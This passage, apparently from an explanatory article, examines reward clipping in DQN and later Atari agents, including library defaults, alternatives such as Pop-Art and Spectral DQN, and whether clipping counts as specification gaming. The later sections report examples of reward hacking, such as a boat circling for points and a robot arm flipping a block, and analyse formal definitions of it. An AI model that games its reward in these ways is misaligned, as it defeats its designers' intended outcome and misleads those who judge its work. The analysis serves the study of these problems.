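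## Do later agents still clip rewards?

Many later agents still clip rewards, and several popular software libraries clip Atari rewards by default. Since 2018, some of the strongest agents have learned from unclipped rewards. They also differ from DQN in many other ways, so it is hard to tell how much the unclipped rewards contributed to their high scores.

### Software defaults

Researchers usually connect an agent to the emulator through a software library, which often clips the rewards. These are the current defaults in five widely used packages.

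| Software | Clips by default? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stable-Baselines3 | Yes | Sign of the reward |
| CleanRL (PPO for Atari) | Yes | Sign of the reward |
| Dopamine | Yes | Bounds of -1 and 1 |
| Arcade Learning Environment, vector version | Yes | Bounds of -1 and 1 |
| Gymnasium, standard Atari wrapper | No | None |

The Atari wrapper in Stable-Baselines3 adds up the rewards from skipped frames before clipping them, as DeepMind's own program appears to do (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*). CleanRL lists the same clipping wrapper among the nine Atari-specific details of its PPO program. In 2025, Castro used Dopamine, Google's library for DQN and related agents, to train the DQN agents for his experiments.

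The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing* has no option to clip rewards and returns the sum of the raw rewards from the skipped frames. Castro's table of defaults nonetheless lists clipping as on in Gymnasium too, which is the most common general interface for reinforcement learning. The foundation maintains both Gymnasium and the Arcade Learning Environment, a test suite whose newer vector version runs many copies of a game at once. In its *ALE Vector Environment Guide*, the foundation instructs users to turn clipping off in the vector version if they want it to match Gymnasium.

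A researcher who switches from one Farama interface to the other without checking this setting therefore changes the agent's goal. The same oversight can also distort measured scores. Stable-Baselines3 and the vector version both clip rewards before returning them, so their sum is a count of scoring steps. A full chain of four ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man would add 4 to that total instead of 3,000.

The choice between the sign rule and the bounds matters only if someone rescales the rewards first. Dividing by 100 makes a pellet worth 0.1. The sign rule turns that into 1. The bounds leave it at 0.1, so the agent can still tell a pellet from a ghost by its reward.

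Gymnasium users who want clipping can add a separate wrapper, which the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.transform_reward* dates to version 1.0.0. They choose the bounds and can leave one unset. An upper bound of 1 with no lower bound would cap every gain at 1 point but leave a loss of 1,000 unchanged. If a user places the clipping wrapper underneath the frame-skipping wrapper, it clips the reward from each frame separately.

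### Agents that learn from raw rewards

DQN variants and PPO agents built on these libraries usually clip rewards. Most agents that learn from raw rewards use one of three methods. Pop-Art normalises the training targets. The second method, compressed values, trains the network on Q-values after a function has shrunk the large ones. DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment, predicts quantities on a logarithmic scale and converts them back.

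Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, describe compressed values as the dominant method for raw rewards in Atari at the time. Several large agents used it, including Agent57, which was then the state of the art. The usual function is

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1\right)+\varepsilon x$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. Leaving out the last term, a return of 10 becomes 2.3 and a return of 3,000 becomes 53.8. The logarithm that Hester and colleagues used shrinks each reward, which changes the agent's goal. Here the program converts the next estimate back into points, adds the raw reward, and compresses the total again, so the best policy stays the same as long as each action has a certain outcome.

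When outcomes are uncertain, the agent's goal shifts a little because the network averages compressed values. In the earlier choice between 10 certain points and a 1% chance of 1,600, the gamble is worth 16 points on average, but its compressed average corresponds to only about one point, so the agent should take the 10. Such an agent receives unclipped rewards but may still be too cautious about rare large ones.

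### Above the average human in 40 of 42 games

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen et al., 2018) introduced compressed values in an agent that did better than the average human in 40 of 42 Atari games. Unlike DQN, the agent learned from raw rewards. It also learned from recordings of human play and used a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99.

Either of the other two changes could account for a large part of the result. Recordings of human play had already been enough on their own for a high score in Private Eye. For an unclipped agent, raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the discounted value of a fourth ghost 600 steps in the future from 3.8 points to about 878, so the agent should prefer the ghost to a pellet it could eat now.

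A longer horizon wouldn't have had the same effect on a clipped agent. If the agent eats a pellet about every tenth step, as before, its clipped return at a discount factor of 0.999 is about 100 instead of 10, but a detour delays ten times as much future reward. The longest detour worth making for a single reward is still nine steps, however many points the reward is worth. So raw rewards may well have been necessary for some of what the 2018 agent achieved, but we can't tell from the total of 40 games how much they contributed.

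According to Dann and Thangarajah, Pohlen and colleagues also found that compressed values did significantly better than Pop-Art. Both methods keep the raw rewards, so the comparison is between two replacements for clipping.

### Games whose rewards grow

In some games the rewards get larger as play goes on. In Video Pinball, for example, a player can build up a bonus multiplier that raises the points for every bumper hit until the ball is lost. Dann and Thangarajah called such rewards progressive and suspected that they hinder agents that learn from raw rewards. Prediction errors tend to grow with the size of the returns, so once an agent reaches the high-scoring part of a game, the errors from that part dominate its training. The agent then gets worse at the earlier, low-scoring part and can no longer reach the high-scoring one.

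They built two extreme games to test this. Exponential Pong is ordinary Pong with every reward multiplied by $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of points the player has already scored. A perfect 21-0 win is worth

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{20} = 2{,}097{,}151$$

and half of that comes from the last point. The other game, Ponglantis, starts as Pong and switches to Atlantis once the player has scored 10 points. Rewards in Atlantis are roughly 1,000 times larger, and the game ends when the player loses a life there.

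Dann and Thangarajah trained a Pop-Art agent and a version of DQN with compressed values, five times each. Both essentially failed at Exponential Pong, although DQN-type agents normally do well in Pong. In Ponglantis, the Pop-Art agent made no real progress beyond the Pong phase. This is probably because the first large rewards from Atlantis make Pop-Art divide all its targets by a large number, which leaves almost no signal from Pong. The agent with compressed values eventually made some progress in Atlantis.

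They then reduced the Atlantis rewards that the agents received, to find out how large a jump each method could tolerate.

| Jump in reward size | Pop-Art | Compressed values |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 times | No real progress past Pong | Some progress in Atlantis |
| About 100 times | Still poor | Much better |
| About 10 times | Learned reliably | Much better |

In the reversed game, where Atlantis came first, all the agents improved steadily. The failure therefore came from having to play well for small rewards to reach the large ones, and not from the mixture of large and small rewards alone. The agent with compressed values still did worse in the reversed game than in the easiest version of Ponglantis, which suggests that it also had some difficulty with the size of the Atlantis rewards.

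The prediction errors in Exponential Pong fit this account. Dann and Thangarajah measured the percentage error at each score the player had reached. Pop-Art's errors rose sharply as soon as the agent reached middling scores. With compressed values, the errors at low scores stayed near 5%, but the agent never learned accurate values for positions beyond about 7 points. Each time it improved, its estimates for the early game became less accurate and it played that part worse, so it rarely spent long enough in later positions to learn about them.

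### Splitting each reward into bounded parts

The proposed remedy, Spectral DQN, splits each reward into 21 parts. The parts are like a row of buckets that hold 1, 2, 4, 8 points and so on. The program pours the reward into the buckets, starting with the smallest, and records what fraction of each is full. Rewards from Ms. Pac-Man would be split as follows.

| Raw reward | Full buckets | Next bucket |
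|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 (pellet) | 3 | 0.38 full |
| 200 (first ghost) | 7 | 0.57 full |
| 1,600 (fourth ghost) | 10 | 0.56 full |

A loss fills the buckets with negative numbers. Every part thus lies between -1 and 1, and the network learns a separate Q-value, $Q_i$, for each. To choose an action, the program weights these by the size of the buckets and adds them up:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=0}^{20} 2^i\, Q_i(s,a)$$

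The sum is the ordinary Q-value in raw points, so the agent's goal does not change. The smallest bucket holds one point, and Atari scores change in whole points, so its contents are always -1, 0 or 1, which is exactly DQN's clipped reward. Spectral DQN in effect learns the clipped return and adds 20 further estimates that carry the information about reward size.

The agent weights the parts by size when it acts, but not when it learns. Dann and Thangarajah gave the errors in all the parts roughly equal influence during training, so that a point in a low-scoring part of the game still had a noticeable effect on the network. When they weighted the errors by bucket size instead, the agent did worse in both extreme games than the agent with compressed values. They also had to correct the updates to the lower layers for the typical size of each part's targets. Without that correction, performance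 collapsed in four of the six ordinary Atari games they tried.

With both adjustments, Spectral DQN scored far higher in Ponglantis than the other two agents. In Exponential Pong, it improved suddenly after about 25 million frames, around when its errors fell below 5%, and eventually beat the computer player comfortably on average.

None of the agents in this experiment clipped rewards. Clipping would have turned Exponential Pong back into ordinary Pong, which clipped agents can play almost perfectly. A perfect win is also the best possible result under the exponential scoring, so the same play maximizes both the clipped and the raw reward, and the clipped reward is far easier to learn from. Clipping would also remove the thousandfold jump in Ponglantis. These two games show a weakness of the replacements for clipping that clipping itself would probably have avoided.

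### Six ordinary Atari games

Dann and Thangarajah also tested the three agents in Bowling, Centipede, Ms. Pac-Man, Chopper Command, Video Pinball and Fishing Derby. They chose the first three because van Hasselt and colleagues had found clipping harmful in those games. The results are learning curves of scores during training, averaged over five runs, rather than scores from separate tests.

Spectral DQN noticeably beat both other agents in Bowling, Chopper Command and Video Pinball. It lost to the agent with compressed values in Centipede and did at least as well as both in the remaining two games. The Video Pinball result fits the idea about growing rewards and may help explain why the 2016 Pop-Art agent did much worse than the clipped one in that game. No ordinary Atari game has a jump as extreme as Ponglantis does, but Pop-Art already struggled with a jump by a factor of 100.

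Rewards also grow in Ms. Pac-Man, where each ghost eaten in a chain is worth more than the last. But the ghosts come so close together that an agent can take the whole chain into account from the start, and it doesn't have to get through a long phase of low rewards first.

Growing rewards can't explain the improvement in Bowling. Dann and Thangarajah suggest that the network learns a better representation of the screen when it has to predict several quantities at once. Small rewards may also be more informative than their size would indicate. In Video Pinball, hitting a spinner earns only one point but can change the ball's speed a great deal. Equal weights in training keep the network from neglecting such events when other rewards are in the thousands, and clipping has a similar effect.

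In Centipede, losing a life triggers a stream of small rewards. Dann and Thangarajah think these may have led Spectral DQN to overestimate the return from dying, because large rewards also fill the small buckets and the network may have learned to predict small and large rewards together. Their agents treated a lost life as the end of the game, so this explanation works only if at least some of the small rewards arrive before the program registers the loss.

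The same stream could affect a clipped agent more directly, because each small reward in it would count as much as a hit on the most valuable target. If the training episode continues after a lost life, the agent would collect all of these rewards for dying. Hessel and colleagues let episodes continue this way, which might be why their clipped agent got stuck in Centipede.

### Direct tests in newer agents

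Few researchers have changed only the clipping in a newer agent. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* reports the largest test of this kind, which took more than 10,000 hours on A100 GPUs and covered Atari and a set of simulated control tasks. The researchers thought DreamerV3's techniques might improve PPO in general, but found that they did not. In Atari, PPO did worse without clipping, and the techniques made up for most of that loss but not all of it, so a researcher who just wants a good average score has little reason to switch. The two agents could still play some games quite differently despite similar averages, as happened in 2016.

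There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that trains the same agent on both clipped and raw rewards and describes how it plays as well as what it scores. Castro's 2025 paper discusses clipping as one of several choices that researchers often leave unstated, but his experiments vary other settings, such as frame skipping and the rule about lives. He recommends that researchers focus less on totals over many games and analyse each game separately. The most detailed published descriptions of how agents play with and without clipping are still those from 2016.

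## Is this a case of specification gaming?

Whether this is specification gaming depends on whether the term requires a loophole. The clipped agent did what it was rewarded for in training and missed points that its evaluators counted, which meets the broader definitions. But it didn't exploit a flaw in the reward, and its designers knew how the reward differed from the score.

### The literal objective and the intended outcome

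In the DeepMind blog post *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective" without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over instead of lifting it. In another, an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners earned a reward for each green block it hit along the course. It learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

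The clipped agent in Ms. Pac-Man met its literal objective by scoring often. It is less clear whether the agent missed the intended outcome. It did if DeepMind wanted the highest possible score, but DeepMind mainly wanted one program to learn 49 games with the same settings, and DQN's results suggest that this largely worked.

The boat is the closer parallel, because its designers had also changed the reward to make learning easier. Krakovna and colleagues warn that such added rewards can change the best policy unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that each one equals the change in a value assigned to each situation. Clipping is equivalent to adding -9 to the reward for a pellet and -1,599 to the reward for a fourth ghost. These additions can't be potential-based, because they reverse the ranking of the two routes through the maze.

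*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler test. Each of its small environments has a performance function that the agent doesn't see, and the paper calls it a specification problem when this function differs from the reward. If the raw score is the performance function, clipping creates a specification problem in Ms. Pac-Man. But the test classifies the task, not the agent's behavior, so the problem exists before the agent has learned anything.

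### Definitions that require a loophole

Many researchers use "reward hacking" to mean much the same thing as specification gaming. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes reward hacking as getting more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. The robot arm did this when it flipped the block. The agent trained on clipped rewards gets a reward of 1 for eating a pellet, as DeepMind intended, and eating pellets is an ordinary way to play the game.

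*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) treats specification gaming and reward hacking as synonyms and requires the agent to exploit flaws, ambiguities or unintended shortcuts. But it then lists specification gaming as only one of six kinds of reward hacking. Another is proxy optimisation, in which the agent optimises a measure that correlates poorly with the real goal. This better describes what clipping does in Ms. Pac-Man, although in many other Atari games the clipped reward is a good guide to the score.

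Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use "reward hacking" more broadly, for undesirable outcomes that result from optimising a misspecified objective. They add that most published examples are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective. The missed ghosts would count as a benign example under this definition. But Marklund and colleagues attribute misspecification to human preferences being too complex to write down. DeepMind didn't have that difficulty, since the emulator reported the exact change in score after every action. In 2013, DeepMind lacked a reliable way to learn from those numbers in every game.

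### What the designers knew

Mnih and colleagues warned in 2013 that the agent would be unable to tell large rewards from small ones. This is the best reason not to call the case specification gaming, at least if the term is meant to warn about surprises. The robot arm's designers learned something about their reward from the flipped block, whereas DeepMind already knew about the drawback of clipping and accepted it to make training easier.

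But Krakovna and colleagues' definition doesn't mention what designers know. If the Lego researchers had foreseen the flip and kept the reward anyway, the agent would still have flipped the block. Foresight matters for judging the designers, but it doesn't change the relation between the agent's behaviour and the score. The 2013 warning was also general, with no prediction of which games would suffer or how an agent would play them. The detailed descriptions of play came three years later.

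*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015) includes the game score "with no modification" in a list of what the agent was given, but it also explains that DeepMind clipped the rewards during training. Both statements can be true if the first describes what the emulator passes to the program and the clipping is part of the learning method. DeepMind also tested the agent on the unmodified score. Still, a reader who saw only the list would reasonably conclude that DQN learned to maximise the game score.

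Krakovna and colleagues also say that exploiting a loophole is unimportant when researchers use Atari games to test whether a learning algorithm can achieve the objective it was given, but matters a great deal when they want a robot to stack blocks. Clipping, which their post doesn't discuss, complicates the first case because DQN was trained on clipped rewards but evaluated on the full game score. A low score in Ms. Pac-Man could therefore mean that the algorithm learned badly, or that it learned the clipped objective well.

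### A formal test

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. It compares a true reward with a proxy, the reward that the agent trains on in its place. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected return under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

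$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Suppose two Ms. Pac-Man policies differ only in that $\pi$ takes the pellet route and $\pi'$ takes the ghost route. The pellet route has the higher clipped return and the lower raw return, so changing from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot whose proxy works almost exactly like clipping. The true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, but the proxy gives 1 for each. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because it gives the robot more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

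Even the safe version fails if the robot may act at random. Suppose it always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom one time in five. Its average proxy return is 1.2, higher than the 1 it would get for cleaning only the kitchen, but its average true return is 1.3, lower than the 2 for the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all policies that choose actions based on the current situation, with or without randomness, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one ranks all policies as equal.

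Clipping passes this strict test in Pong, where it changes nothing. It fails in Ms. Pac-Man, and it must also fail in Time Pilot, where the clipped agent scored more than the unclipped one. The definition therefore can't distinguish games in which clipping hurt from games in which it helped. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also doesn't account for how many points the agent loses or how likely training is to find the worse policy.

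The definition leaves out discounting too, because it uses the same discount factor for both returns. An agent that trains on raw rewards has a proxy identical to the true reward, so the pair is unhackable by definition. The unclipped agent in Time Pilot trained this way and still got a poor raw score, perhaps because it was short-sighted.

Skalse and colleagues describe a typical pattern in reward hacking, in which the true reward first rises with the proxy, then collapses while the proxy keeps rising. The published Ms. Pac-Man scores show no such collapse. The agent trained with clipped rewards scored far above random play, and the complaint about clipping is that the agent could have scored higher. But these scores come from the best version of the agent found during training, so they would not show a collapse late in training.

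Laidlaw and colleagues propose a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some ordinary reference policy. The proxy is then hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition, with $r$ for the true reward and $\tilde r$ for the proxy:

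$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For Ms. Pac-Man, clipping would almost certainly pass if the reference is random play. It is hard to say whether it would pass if the reference is the human tester, because the condition concerns a perfect player of the clipped game, and the 2016 agent did not play perfectly. A perfect player might clear level after level and outscore the tester on pellets alone.

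### Different rewards for limited agents

Other researchers defend training agents on rewards that differ from the designer's goal. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) introduced the optimal reward problem, which is to find the training reward that leads an agent to do best by the designer's own measure. That reward can differ from the measure itself because real agents have limited foresight, memory and training.

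In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this with a simulated bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. When it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible. In one experiment, the bird could see a worm only when standing on it and could not remember where it had already looked. The researchers searched for the best reward for this bird among combinations of a reward for eating and a reward for taking actions it had not taken recently in the same place.

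| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---:|
| Trained on worms eaten | 0.01 |
| Random actions | 6.0 |
| Trained on the best reward found | 74.5 |
| Able to keep track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

The best reward gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as eating, although the designer cared only about eating. It led the bird to search the corridors systematically, which made up for much of its poor memory. In another experiment, the researchers varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. A reward that differed from the designer's goal helped most at intermediate depths. It made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, or to one that could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm.

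A third experiment is closer to DQN because the agent used Q-learning, though without a neural network. The agent had to swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line in as few steps as possible. Rewarding it for the height of the tip worked better than penalizing it for each step, except at the coarsest level of detail in its value estimates.

Several Atari results fit this argument. Clipping kept an advantage over Pop-Art in the 2019 comparison by Hessel and colleagues, and the clipped agent did better in Time Pilot. Hessel and colleagues make the same point about discounting. It often raises even the undiscounted score because a shorter horizon makes learning easier.

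Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that rewards that differ from the designer's goal should help less as agents become less limited. The experiment in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, which used one network for all 57 games, is consistent with this. Clipping raised the median score far less once Pop-Art had removed the difficulty of differing reward scales. Krakovna and colleagues similarly argue that correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm may find an unintended solution that a weaker one would miss.

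The defence has a gap, because DeepMind chose plus or minus one for convenience and applied it to every game, whereas Sorg and colleagues searched for a good reward. Their candidates included the designer's own reward, so a perfect search could never do worse than that reward. The agent that Schaul and colleagues built to choose among clipped and raw goals comes closer to the theory, since it could drop clipping where clipping lowered the score. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, had already proposed a way to adjust the reward while the agent is learning.

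### Clipping as a safeguard

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) write in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that "simply capping the maximum possible reward" may be an effective way to prevent reward hacking in some cases. A cap can remove the incentive for strategies that have a small chance of an extreme payoff, but it would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes so that it sees no dirt. They add that designers might need to cap the total reward instead of the reward at each step.

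DQN caps the reward at each step, but an agent can still collect small rewards repeatedly. In an invented example, a boat earns 10 points for each block it hits and 1,000 for finishing the race, and it has time either to hit 500 blocks or to finish. Hitting blocks would earn 5,000 points against 1,000 for finishing, and clipping would change those totals to 500 and 1.

| Reward rule | Circling | Finishing |
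|---|---:|---:|
| Raw points | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Each reward capped at 1 | 500 | 1 |
| Total capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Circling already earns five times as many raw points as finishing, and capping each reward increases that ratio to 500 to one. Capping the total removes the advantage of circling, but finishing still doesn't score higher.

A cap on the total would have helped DeepMind little. It would not shrink a single reward of 1,600 points, so the problem with the learning rate would remain. If the cap in Ms. Pac-Man were 3,000 points, an agent that had eaten one full chain of ghosts would earn nothing more by continuing, although DeepMind wanted it to score as many points as possible.

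A safety cap is meant to make extreme rewards unattractive, but in Atari those rewards are legitimate. Chasing a fourth ghost in Ms. Pac-Man is risky but earns many points, and good players do it. Clipping also shrinks large penalties, whereas the limit on maximum reward that Amodei and colleagues propose would leave them at full size.
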